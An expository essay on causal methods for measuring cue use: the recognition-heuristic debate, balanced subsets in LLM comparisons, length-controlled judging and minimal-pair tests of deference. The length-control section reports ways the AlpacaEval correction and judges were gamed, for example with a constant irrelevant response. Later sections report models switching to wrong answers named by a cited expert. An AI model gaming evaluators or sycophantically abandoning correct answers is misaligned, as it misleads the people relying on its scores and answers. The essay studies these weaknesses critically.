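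Goldstein and Gigerenzer came closer to changing recognition itself in an experiment that showed 16 Munich residents the names of American cities in weekly sessions. In the fourth week, some pairs contained a name the participant had first seen in the experiment and a completely new one. Participants chose the familiar name 74% of the time. Because they had little chance to know anything else about either city, this is better evidence that recognition affects choices. However, the new names came from a list of somewhat smaller cities rather than a random draw. The experiment also does not show that people ignore other knowledge when they have it.

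The paper also describes a different strategy that would produce the same choices. Someone might count the favourable facts they know about each city and pick the one with more. They would know none about a city they had never heard of, so they would never prefer it to one they recognised.

### Setting recognition against knowledge

Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, objected that people who recognise Berlin usually also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so almost any theory would predict that they choose it as the larger of two cities. To separate recognition from knowledge of size, Oppenheimer paired cities near Stanford University, which people there recognised and knew to be small, with invented ones such as Heingjing and Rio Del Sol. The 50 participants chose the real city on 37% of the 81 trials where it was the only one they recognised.

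A second experiment, with 172 students, used places that are well known for reasons unrelated to size, including Chernobyl, Nantucket and Timbuktu. The students chose the real place on slightly over 40% of 410 trials, again significantly less than half. Both results contradict the claim that people always choose the place they recognize. They do not show that recognition had no effect, because Oppenheimer did not compare choices about the same places with and without recognition. The second result also suggests that the students knew or guessed something about the places' sizes, since choosing at random would give about 50%.

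Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, replied that they had never expected people to follow recognition everywhere. The Chicago students knew they were comparing real German cities. An invented city does not belong to any real group of cities, so neither the participants nor the experimenter could estimate how often recognition would be right. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also argued that knowing a city is small is direct knowledge of its size rather than a further cue to it, so there may be nothing left to infer.

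The second reply works better against Oppenheimer's first experiment than against his second. It also weakens the original evidence for the heuristic, because knowing that Berlin is large is the same kind of knowledge. Choices based on such knowledge should not count for the heuristic if they do not count against it.

People appear to follow recognition more where it is a better guide. Across 43 experiments or conditions, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.57 between the validity of recognition and how often people's choices agreed with it. In one study of Swiss cities, people's choices agreed with recognition 89% of the time for population, where its validity was 86%, and 54% of the time for distance from the centre of the country, where its validity was 51%. In *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*, Hilbig and Richter (2011) accept that people adjust in this way, but point out that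 the simple rule does not explain how people know when to follow it.

### Measuring exclusive reliance on recognition

Hilbig and Pohl proposed a better test in *Recognizing Users of the Recognition Heuristic* (2008). Their discrimination index is

P(choose the recognised city | it is larger) − P(choose the recognised city | it is smaller).

Someone who relies on recognition alone cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, so their index should be about zero. In one of Hilbig and Pohl's experiments, the two rates were 82% and 76%, which gives an index of 0.06. The participants must have had some information beyond recognition, although Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the difference slight and said it was unclear what that information was. A person who guesses at random will also score zero, so an index of zero does not prove that someone relied on recognition alone.

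Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2010), in *One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled*, developed a measure called the r-model, which estimates how often people rely on recognition alone. It supposes that, when a person recognises one of two cities, they go by recognition alone with probability r and otherwise use their knowledge, which gives the right answer with probability b. The model estimates b from pairs in which the person recognises both cities, where recognition cannot decide. If the recognised city is larger in a proportion a of the pairs, then

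adherence rate = r + (1 − r) × [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

The part in square brackets is how often knowledge happens to favour the recognised city. Under the same assumptions, the discrimination index is (1 − r)(2b − 1). To check the model, the researchers told some participants to follow recognition, and the estimate of r rose.

Hilbig (2010), in *Precise models deserve precise measures*, compared the measures on simulated people whose strategies he had programmed. Each of eleven data sets contained 1,000 of them, and the share who relied on recognition alone ranged from 1% to 99%. The average errors were:

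| Simulated conditions | Adherence rate | Discrimination index | r-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Occasional slips in choosing | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Slips, with recognition 90% valid | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Slips, with correlated cues | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Even in ideal conditions, the adherence rate overstated reliance on recognition by as much as 0.61. The r-model did best overall, but it was least accurate when recognition and knowledge were correlated, with errors of up to 0.18. The simulation also favoured the r-model, because none of the simulated people weighed the two cues together. Someone who counts favourable facts, and knows at least one about every city they recognise, would always choose a recognised city over an unrecognised one, and the r-model would wrongly estimate r at 1.

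Hilbig also used data from an experiment in which Glöckner and Bröder gave participants three further facts about each city. These facts allowed the experimenters to compare each person's choices with the predictions of several strategies, and they classified up to 36% of the participants as users of noncompensatory strategies such as the recognition heuristic. The adherence rate was 0.71, while the r-model's estimate of exclusive reliance, calculated without the extra facts, was 0.40.

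### One experiment, two readings

The two sides disagreed most directly about an experiment by Richter and Späth (2006). German participants learned whether American cities they recognised had international airports, and then compared them with cities they did not recognise. They chose the recognised city 98% of the time when it had an airport, 95% when they had no information about an airport, and 82% when they learned it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other knowledge.

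Gigerenzer and Goldstein obtained the individual results and came to a different conclusion. Even when the city had no airport, most participants chose it 97% to 100% of the time, so the fall in the average came from a minority. This is good evidence that this one fact did not change most participants' choices, but weaker evidence that they used no other facts. A person who recognises Boston may also know about its universities, which would favour it with or without an airport.

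Hilbig and Richter applied the r-model to the same data and estimated r at 0.80, compared with an adherence rate of 0.91. For 20 of the 28 participants, they could reject the hypothesis that the person relied on recognition alone at least 96% of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein objected that this standard was too strict, since no model of judgement predicts that well in all situations. When Hilbig and Richter allowed for slips, the recognition heuristic fit nine participants better, the r-model fit twelve better, and neither was clearly better for the other seven. This analysis did not support the claim that most participants relied on recognition alone, though some of them may have.

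Defenders of the recognition heuristic also asked what people were doing if they weren't using it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein knew of only one study, by Marewski and colleagues, that had tested the heuristic against fully specified models in which people weigh recognition with other cues. None of the five alternative models predicted choices better than the heuristic. Hilbig noted that Glöckner and Bröder had found the opposite, partly because they had tested different alternatives.

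Response times raised a similar problem. Hilbig and Pohl had found that people chose a recognised city faster when they knew more about it, which suggested that they were using that knowledge. Pachur (2011), in *The limited value of precise tests of the recognition heuristic*, replied that people also recognise such cities faster, so they might answer sooner without using anything else they know. Pachur reanalysed the response times of 105 people, adjusting for speed of recognition. The 51 who did not always choose the recognised city were considerably slower when more of their knowledge contradicted recognition. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in the 54 who always chose it, so some of them may have considered the other facts without changing their answers.

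### What a high adherence rate is worth

Pachur, who defended the heuristic, agreed that the discrimination index and the r-model were important improvements on adherence rates, but he disputed the value of showing that a model is imperfect without offering a better one. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* later described a consensus that the heuristic accounts for some people's behaviour in some circumstances, and continuing disagreement about the one-cue claim.

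In the r-model, the adherence rate can never be lower than r, so apart from slips it sets an upper limit on how often someone relies on recognition alone. A rate of 54%, as in the judgements of distance in Switzerland, therefore rules out heavy reliance. A high rate leaves a wide range of possibilities, because it has to be compared with the rate people would reach without relying on recognition alone. On Hilbig and Richter's estimates for the American cities (a = 0.88 and b = 0.59), someone who never relied on recognition alone would still choose the recognised city 57% of the time, and someone who counted favourable facts could choose it every time.

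## Statistical adjustment and balanced sets of questions

How often a model's answers agree with a cue means little until one knows how often they would have agreed without it. Researchers can't usually observe that second rate, but they can approximate it by comparing questions that differ in the cue and match in the other things that affect the answer. The calculation is a weighted average. If z stands for the values of those other variables, then

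P(answer | do(cue)) = Σ P(answer | cue, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over all values of z. In the earlier example of a complete reversal, cue A seemed to lower accuracy by 26 points because most A-aligned items were hard. Cue B was aligned on half of the 200 items, so each row of that table gets a weight of one half. Accuracy is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% with A aligned and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% with A misaligned, which recovers the true effect of 10 points.

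A researcher can balance the questions instead of reweighting them, by selecting a subset in which every combination of the cues occurs equally often. Both methods give a correct result only if z includes every common cause of the cue and the answer. Lehmann and colleagues used a balanced subset of their comparisons of rivers, cities and other entities. They also intervened on one of the cues, so their study allows a direct comparison of adjustment and intervention.

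### Twelve prompts for each pair

The ten models came from four families and had between one billion and 32 billion parameters. The questions covered ten numerical attributes, including river length, city population, stadium capacity, celebrities' follower counts and the hotness of chilli peppers. For most attributes the researchers took about 1,000 entities, starting with the most viewed. They paired each entity with two random partners, one from the lower-valued half of the list and one from the higher-valued half, so the set contained both close comparisons and easy ones.

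Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, once in each order for each of six wordings. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller. For the 196 countries, this makes 196 × 2 × 12 = 4,704 prompts.

The researchers also asked each model about every entity separately, using three differently worded questions, and kept the figure in which the model was most confident. If a reply contained several numbers, they used the one closest to the truth, which makes the models' knowledge look slightly better than it is.

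In the raw questions, the validity of fame ranged from 24% for chemical elements to 68% for countries, and the validity of association ranged from 50% to 68%. Comparing accuracy on the raw aligned and misaligned questions would therefore have mixed the effect of fame with the effects of association and knowledge.

### A subset with sixteen cells

Lehmann and colleagues described every prompt by four yes-or-no features:

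- P (popularity): the entity with the larger value is the more famous one.
- O (order): the prompt names that entity first.
- C (co-occurrence): that entity is the one more closely associated with words for large values.
- I (internal knowledge): the model's separate figures rank the pair correctly.

Four such features have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or cells. For each wording, the researchers found the cell with the fewest prompts and sampled that many from each of the others. If the smallest cell holds 20 prompts, the subset has 16 × 20 = 320 prompts. Each model needs its own subset, because I depends on the model's figures.

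In a fully balanced subset, O, C and I are each true for half the prompts where P is true and half where P is false. This makes q₁ − q₀ zero for each of them, so none can distort the comparison or produce Simpson's paradox.

| Feature | Risk ratio in the balanced subset |
|---|---|
| Order | the largest of the three cues in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
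| Own figures correct | larger in bigger models, around 1.5 in the biggest |

With a risk ratio of 1.25, a model that is right on 50% of the misaligned items is right on 62.5% of the aligned ones. Because some models prefer the option named second, the researchers reported the larger of the ratio for order and its inverse. That number cannot fall below 1, so chance alone will raise it slightly, but not close to 2.

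Balancing also changes which questions the result applies to. The model's own figures are wrong on half of the balanced subset, but on a much smaller share of the original questions. If the model relies on fame mainly when its figures are poor, the balanced subset will make fame seem more important than it is on the original questions.

### Setting the order, selecting for fame

The researchers set the order of the two names themselves. "The Danube or the Nile?" and "the Nile or the Danube?" are about the same rivers, with the same fame, associations and stored lengths, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the order. This would be true even without balancing, and it means that the risk ratio for order measures the model's use of that cue.

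The study did not manipulate the fame of the rivers. The prompts with P true concern different pairs from those with P false, and the pairs may differ in ways that the four features do not capture. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that their subset controls only for the cues they observed.

The width of the gap between the two values is an obvious candidate, since aligned pairs tend to have wider gaps, which makes them easier. Feature I does not account for this, because it records only whether the model's figures rank the pair correctly, not how far apart they are. A correctly ranked pair counts the same whether the model's figures differ by 4,000 kilometres or by 10.

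### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, gives the minimum strength of an unmeasured confounder that could account for a whole risk ratio. For a ratio above 1 it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The risk ratio for fame is 1.25, so a confounder equally linked to fame and accuracy would need a risk ratio of at least 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.81 with each to explain the whole association. A confounder with a weaker link to one would need a stronger link to the other.

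The formula above follows from a limit on the apparent effect a confounder can produce. If the confounder's risk ratio is r with the cue and s with a correct answer, that effect is at most rs/(r + s − 1). Setting r and s both equal to E and this limit equal to RR, then solving for E, gives the formula.

Suppose that all aligned pairs have a wide gap but only 55% of misaligned pairs do, and that a model is right on 90.5% of wide-gap pairs and 50% of narrow-gap pairs. Both ratios (100% to 55%, and 90.5% to 50%) are about 1.81. The model is then right on 90.5% of aligned pairs and about 72% of misaligned pairs, a ratio of 1.25, even though fame has no effect.

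This is an extreme confounder, and I would not expect the width of the gap alone to be so lopsided.

Smaller ratios are easier to explain by confounding. A ratio of 1.05, for example, has an E-value of only 1.28. Lehmann and colleagues report E-values of roughly 1.1 to 1.6 for popularity and co-occurrence, and accept that unmeasured variables could more easily explain these effects. Several weak confounders could also together explain an effect that none of them could explain alone. The highest E-value, 3.28, is for order in Qwen3-1.7B, where it is hardly needed because the researchers controlled the order.

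### Predicting the choices from the cues

For the statistical predictor mentioned earlier, the researchers fitted a logistic regression of the form

log-odds of choosing the first entity = b₀ + b₁ × (first is more famous) + b₂ × (first is more associated with large values),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and b₀ allows for a preference for one position. They fitted it separately for each model, wording and attribute, and tested it on questions they had left out of the fitting.

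The regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did, but the comparison was uneven because only the regression was fitted to those choices, including any preference for a position. Its weights also don't measure cue use. The regression did best on OLMo2-7B's country comparisons, where it predicted 81% of the choices, but fame and association are both unusually valid cues for countries, so a model that knew the populations would often choose the answers these cues favor.

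Lehmann and colleagues then sorted the answers into four cases:

| Case | Model's own figures | Predictor | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree with the answer | disagrees | numerical reasoning |
| 2 | agree | agrees | either |
| 3 | disagree | agrees | surface cues |
| 4 | disagree | disagrees | unexplained |

Small models had more answers in Case 3 than in Case 1, while large models had more in Case 1. Case 4 was rare in most models. A model that chose at random would have as many answers in Case 4 as in Case 2, so the rarity of Case 4 is reasonable evidence that the figures and the cues together explain much of how the models answer.

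Individual answers are harder to interpret. When the figures and the predictor disagree, a random choice still matches one of them, so it looks like numerical reasoning half the time and like use of a surface cue the other half. The low accuracy in Case 3 also does not show that cues misled the model, because a Case 3 answer is right only if the model's figures rank the two options incorrectly, and they usually rank them correctly.

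### Swapping the names in the ambiguous cases

The researchers reran every Case 2 prompt with the two names swapped and nothing else changed. In OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, about half of these answers stayed in Case 2, and about 30% moved to Case 1, meaning the model kept its choice although the predictor now expected the other entity. Smaller models such as Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often changed their answer as the predictor expected, which put those answers in Case 3.

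The changed answers are good evidence that order matters. The models always produced their most probable continuation, so the answers would not have changed without the swap. This applies even to the changes the predictor did not expect, which Lehmann and colleagues classify as noise or unknown cues.

The unchanged answers are weaker evidence, because the swap left fame and association as they were. A model that always chose the more famous river would also have kept its answer. Lehmann and colleagues take a move to Case 1 as a sign that the model relied on its numerical knowledge, but the swap shows only that order was not decisive for these prompts.

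### Reasoning before answering

The researchers repeated the questions with the three Qwen3 models, this time letting each model write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the model's own figures rose by nearly as much. In the balanced subset, the risk ratios for all three cues became negligible in the two larger models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the influence of order weakened but remained decisive, and the ratios for fame and association stayed about the same.

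The researchers switched reasoning on and off for the same questions, so they could measure its effect on accuracy directly. The fall in the ratio for fame is harder to interpret. The larger models may have stopped using fame. But if reasoning also helped them retrieve better figures, narrow gaps would have been easier to judge, and the ratio would have fallen even if it came from the width of the gap rather than from fame.

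Some of the written reasoning still appealed to fame. When asked whether the Breg or the Krka is shorter, Qwen3-32B wrote that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that longer rivers can have more such features. It correctly chose the Breg, although the Breg was the longer river according to the lengths it had given separately.

### Cues that almost always agree

Statistical adjustment requires questions on which the cues disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, both cues are aligned on 490, both are misaligned on 490, only the first is aligned on 10, and only the second is aligned on 10. A balanced subset can then include just 10 questions from each of the four groups. At an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error for the effect of one cue is about 16 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the cues had been independent and all 1,000 questions usable.

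Regression keeps all the questions and reduces the standard error to about 11 points. It does so by assuming that the effects of the two cues are additive, which may be what the researcher wants to test. If the cues never disagree, neither method can separate their effects, a problem called collinearity.

Rare cells cause the same problem in real data. For Mistral-24B, the balanced subset kept only 90 of 4,703 country comparisons. Even if those 90 prompts were independent, the standard error for a difference between two halves would be about 10 percentage points, which is too large to detect an effect of the size reported for fame. The cells also can't have been equally full, because 90 is not a multiple of 16. The total would fit a subset with one prompt in 15 of the 16 cells for each of the six wordings. Other attributes left far more data (9,888 of 18,246 river comparisons for OLMo2-1B),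 and the main results combine all ten attributes.

The questions in rare cells are also likely to be unusual. A strong model rarely misranks two countries unless their populations are close, so the cells for wrong figures probably contain many near ties. Balancing gives these unusual questions the same weight as ordinary ones.

### Noisy control variables

Adjusting for a confounder can fail to remove its full effect if the confounder is measured poorly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−0.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. Controlling for the ratings failed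 to remove the false association in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, which means that 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. In a linear regression with one confounder and a cue that has no effect, the share of the false effect that remains after adjustment is

(1 − reliability) / (1 − reliability × ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the cue and the confounder. If ρ is 0.5, a quarter of the false effect remains at a reliability of 0.8, and two thirds at 0.4. The number of observations does not appear in the formula, and Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives become more common as samples grow, because the leftover association becomes easier to detect.

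All the control variables in the comparison study are proxies. Page views stand in for fame, and word embeddings stand in for how often words occur together. The figures the model gives for each item separately stand in for whatever it retrieves while comparing, and the two can differ. For example, when asked directly, Qwen3-8B rated the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1,000,000 heat units, below its figure for the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T. When it reasoned about the pair, it put Dragon's Breath at around 2.5 million, which is close to the true value and reverses the ranking.

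An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model ignores fame and always answers from the figures it retrieves while comparing. These figures rank the pair correctly on 75% of the items where fame is aligned and 65% of those where it is misaligned. In both groups, the separately extracted figures give the same ranking as the retrieved ones on 80% of items.

| | Fame aligned | Fame misaligned |
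|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 75% | 65% |
| Accuracy where extracted figures are right | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy where extracted figures are wrong | 43% | 32% |
| Accuracy in a balanced subset | 68% | 60% |

Balancing reduces the risk ratio only from 1.15 to 1.13, which is still within the range that Lehmann and colleagues report for fame. A model that does not use fame could therefore produce their result, although their data do not show that this is how it arose.

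### Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Adjustment is most tempting where an experiment would be expensive. To learn whether word counts in the training data affect a model's answers, researchers would ideally change the data and retrain the model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate this effect without retraining. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older kind of language model that fills in a missing word, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___".

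They first drew a graph of the causal influences they assumed, and used it to decide which variables to adjust for. Then they compared matched cases. For example, they took the two words that occur most often with a subject and checked how often the model chose each in the same sentence. For BERT-base, being the word that occurs most often with the subject raised a word's chance of being chosen by 18.5 percentage points. Being the word that occurs most often with the sentence pattern (such as "was born in") raised it by 12.4 points, and the presence of the exact sentence in the training data raised it by 3.0.

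These estimates depend on the graph and on how well the adjustment worked. Elazar and colleagues sorted the counts into five bins, with everything above 1,000 in the top bin. Paris occurs with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times, so the adjustment treats the two as equally frequent. France is also the correct completion of "Paris is the capital of ___", so a model that had learned this fact would seem to be following the counts. They partly guarded against this by adding sentences about other relations, such as "Safari was sold to ___", where the word that occurs most often with Safari (Apple) is unlikely to be correct. They called unobserved confounding the Achilles heel of such studies and left the analysis of its possible size to later work.

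Later studies improved on the intervention and the measurement. Kandpal and colleagues, as described earlier, deleted documents and retrained a model. *LMEnt* identified the entities mentioned in each passage, so that researchers could count mentions more accurately. At least 97% of the passages it retrieved for an entity were about that entity, even when it retrieved many, while the precision of one alternative fell to 27%. Better counts reduce the error from noisy controls, but they do not adjust for confounders that researchers have not measured.

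### Length control for model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, and many judges prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what this win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted

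log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term,

where φ is the weight of length for that model, and the tanh function makes each additional difference in length count for less. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted chance of winning over all the instructions.

The correction made the score much less sensitive to wordiness. A GPT-4 model's win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), which runs Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of only 0.91 between the corrected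 score and the Arena rankings of 20 leading models.

Collinearity made it possible to game the length correction. If someone cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, length and poor quality become almost impossible to separate, and the regression attributes the losses to length. With this trick, a set of GPT-4 answers with a raw win rate of only 3.7% got a corrected rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% by adding a penalty on large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. Averaging separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, which is closer to using a balanced subset, was far more vulnerable because one of the two groups could be very small.

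AlpacaEval's leaderboard still ranks models by the corrected rate, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), but Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates its last official update to December 2024. The leaderboard is therefore out of date as a guide to current models, but length correction is still in use. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer test of the same kind, has a built-in length correction, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used to compare training methods.

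In August 2024, LMSYS extended Chatbot Arena's regression to control for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone. Controlling for length does not make a judge reliable in other respects. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction.

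A more basic objection is that longer answers may be better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that a GPT-4 judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. But when they repeated the same answer three times, the repeated version won less than half the time against the original. They concluded that length affects the judge mainly because longer answers contain more information. If so, part of the effect of an answer's content on the judge's preference passes through length, and removing the effect of length also removes some real quality. Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids the regression's assumptions, but a model still gets no credit for information that needs more space.

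Whether to control for length therefore depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing an assistant may want credit for thoroughness, while someone checking for padding will not. Separating thoroughness from padding requires changing the answers, not just adjusting the win rates. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was the other expanded to nearly three times its length, with no intended gain in quality. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer far more often than the shorter one (a difference of 44 percentage points), whereas Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one slightly more often (12 points, or six pairs). When the shorter answer was instead a complete answer cut short, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

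## Changing one cue at a time

A more direct method than adjustment is to change the cue and leave everything else as it was, as with Soumik's padded answers. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the cue under test. For example, one might ask whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and the other might ask the same question and add that a geographer chose the Danube. The order swap that Lehmann and colleagues used also produces minimal pairs.

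To measure the effect over many questions, let Yᵢ(1) be 1 if the model gives a particular answer to question i with the cue and 0 if it gives any other answer, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same without the cue. The average difference over n questions,

(1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)],

estimates P(answer | do(cue)) − P(answer | do(no cue)), which is cue use. Statisticians call it the average treatment effect. In a medical trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so researchers need two groups of patients. A language model can answer the same question twice without remembering its first attempt, so each question can serve as its own control.

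Counting correct answers can understate a cue's effect. If a cue corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed. Counting how often the model picks the option the cue names avoids this problem.

### Cues that name a wrong answer

A cue that names the correct answer can raise accuracy only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time without suggestions but copies every suggestion it sees, correct suggestions will raise its accuracy by 5 points and wrong ones will lower it by 95 points.

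The audit in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (September 2026) used both kinds of cue. The researchers wrote eleven versions of each of 5,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to four models, collecting 220,000 answers. Seven versions added a sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert, the majority of people, another AI assistant, a student, or someone who is right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Two versions attributed the correct option to an expert or to the majority, one had no cue, and one added a filler sentence about where the question came from.

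| Added sentence | Accuracy, all four models |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| Filler | 49.9% |
| An expert chose the correct option | 84.9% |
| An expert chose a wrong option | 30.0% |

Models that know the subject well could score 84.9% without relying on the expert. But with no cue, these models were right about half the time, which leaves a gain of about 36 points to credit to the expert. They must have switched to the correct option on at least about 70% of the questions they had missed (35.7 of the remaining 50.8 points), and on more if the correct cue ever led them to abandon a right answer.

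The filler sentence tests whether adding any text, regardless of content, disturbs the answers. Average accuracy hardly changed with the filler, so a longer prompt does not explain the fall to 30.0%. But the filler did not mention an option, and a model may choose a letter simply because it has just appeared in the prompt. A sentence that mentions option C without recommending it would be a stricter control.

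Each question also needs a fixed wrong option. If the expert named a plausible wrong option and the majority an absurd one, the expert would look more influential for that reason alone. The researchers therefore picked one wrong option per question at random and used it in all seven misleading versions.

Their main measure, described earlier, counts only questions that a model had answered correctly without a cue. This switching rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. The models differed considerably:

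| Model | Expert | Majority | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |

The last two columns come from the closest minimal pairs in the audit, whose prompts differ only in one number. Gemma was very sensitive to that number. Qwen followed the source equally often whether the prompt described it as usually right or usually wrong, so the stated reliability had little effect on its switches in these two conditions. Qwen may have switched because the prompt mentioned an option.

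The researchers acknowledge several flaws. They did not report how often the filler sentence alone moved a correct answer to the chosen wrong option, so readers can't tell how much of a low rate is ordinary instability. This makes little difference to the expert's 41.1%, but Claude's rate of 1.3% for another AI assistant could be entirely noise. The student "guessed" while the other sources "chose", so the wording could explain some of any difference between them. The accuracy figures also have different denominators, because the 49.2% accuracy without a cue counts unusable replies as wrong and the other figures exclude them. On usable replies alone, accuracy without a cue would be about 51.7%, so the expert's correct answers added about 33 points rather than 36.

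A high switching rate is not necessarily a fault. A model that is right half the time would be right more often if it deferred to an expert who is right 90% of the time, and the prompt gave the models no reason to doubt the expert. The rate measures how much a model uses the cue, but whether it should use the cue depends on how often such experts are right. The models also had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first, so the rates may be different in ordinary use.

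### A bare answer and a supporting claim

An expert's opinion can influence a model because it names an answer or because it comes with reasons. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested the two separately on 8,627 questions. One version added an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option, such as a false statement about how part of the liver drains. Another only stated that this option was correct. Two more versions did the same for the correct option, and a fifth had no cue.

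| Model | Chose the wrong option with no cue | With a false supporting claim | With a bare false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The bare answer influenced all three models more than the claim did. But the two cues also differ in directness. The bare answer gives the letter of an option, while the model may have to work out which option the claim supports. The result therefore doesn't show that the models give little weight to evidence. A third version with both the letter and the claim would have helped to separate the effect of directness from the effect of support.

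A high baseline can hide differences between cues. For GPT-5.4, the bare answer beat the supporting claim by 27.2 points when both were false, but by only 3.3 points when both were true. The model was already right on 78.1% of the questions, so neither true cue could raise accuracy much.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also measured the noise that the source-attribution audit left out. They took 444 questions that the smallest model had answered correctly and asked it each one several more times without a cue. It gave a wrong answer 20.5% of the time, but chose the wrong option that the cues would name only 5.2% of the time. With the false claim, it chose that option on 69.4% of the same questions, and with the bare false answer, on 86.0%. Each study has to run this control, because the model's instability depends on how it generates text. Here the model picked its words partly at random, whereas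 the audit used the least random setting.

Each cue in the medical study came from an authority, from the patient, or from no stated source. The bare false answer raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points when an authority gave it and by 4 points when the patient did. Each question had only one source, so these are not minimal pairs. The comparison is between different questions, and the patient's claims also tended to be of a different kind. The gap remained when Linzmayer and Elhadad compared claims of the same kind, and I think it is too large to come from the choice of questions alone. Attaching every source to the same question, as the audit did, would have settled whether the source itself made the difference.

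### Correct and wrong cues after training

Developers can train a model to resist wrong suggestions through consistency training, which rewards it for giving the same answer with and without a cue. If the model then follows fewer wrong cues, it may have become better at judging them, or it may ignore cues more often. A test with only wrong cues gives the same result in both cases.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four such methods to two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and added either a cue naming the correct answer or one naming a different wrong option. Because the model's original answers were wrong, a correct cue could change them, and using the same questions for both cues kept difficulty equal.

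Before training, the models followed each kind of cue, correct or wrong, on more than half of these questions. After training, both rates fell sharply and by similar amounts. The fall for correct cues minus the fall for wrong cues ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods and models. The models had therefore learned to give the cue less weight, with little sign that they had learned when to trust it. This makes sense because a model can fully satisfy the training objective by ignoring every cue, and about 80% of the cues in training were wrong.

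A preference for one letter can make a model look resistant to a cue, just as a preference for one position can hide the effect of another cue. After one of the four methods, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue. Gupta and colleagues found that much of this method's advantage on new kinds of cue disappeared when they accounted for this preference.

### Removing a feature that is already there

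The experiments so far add a sentence to a prompt. Many cues are already in the text, so the experimenter has to remove them instead. In natural language inference, for example, a negative word in the second sentence often signals that the sentence contradicts the first. To test whether a model uses that word, the experimenter can rewrite the sentence without it while keeping the contradiction.

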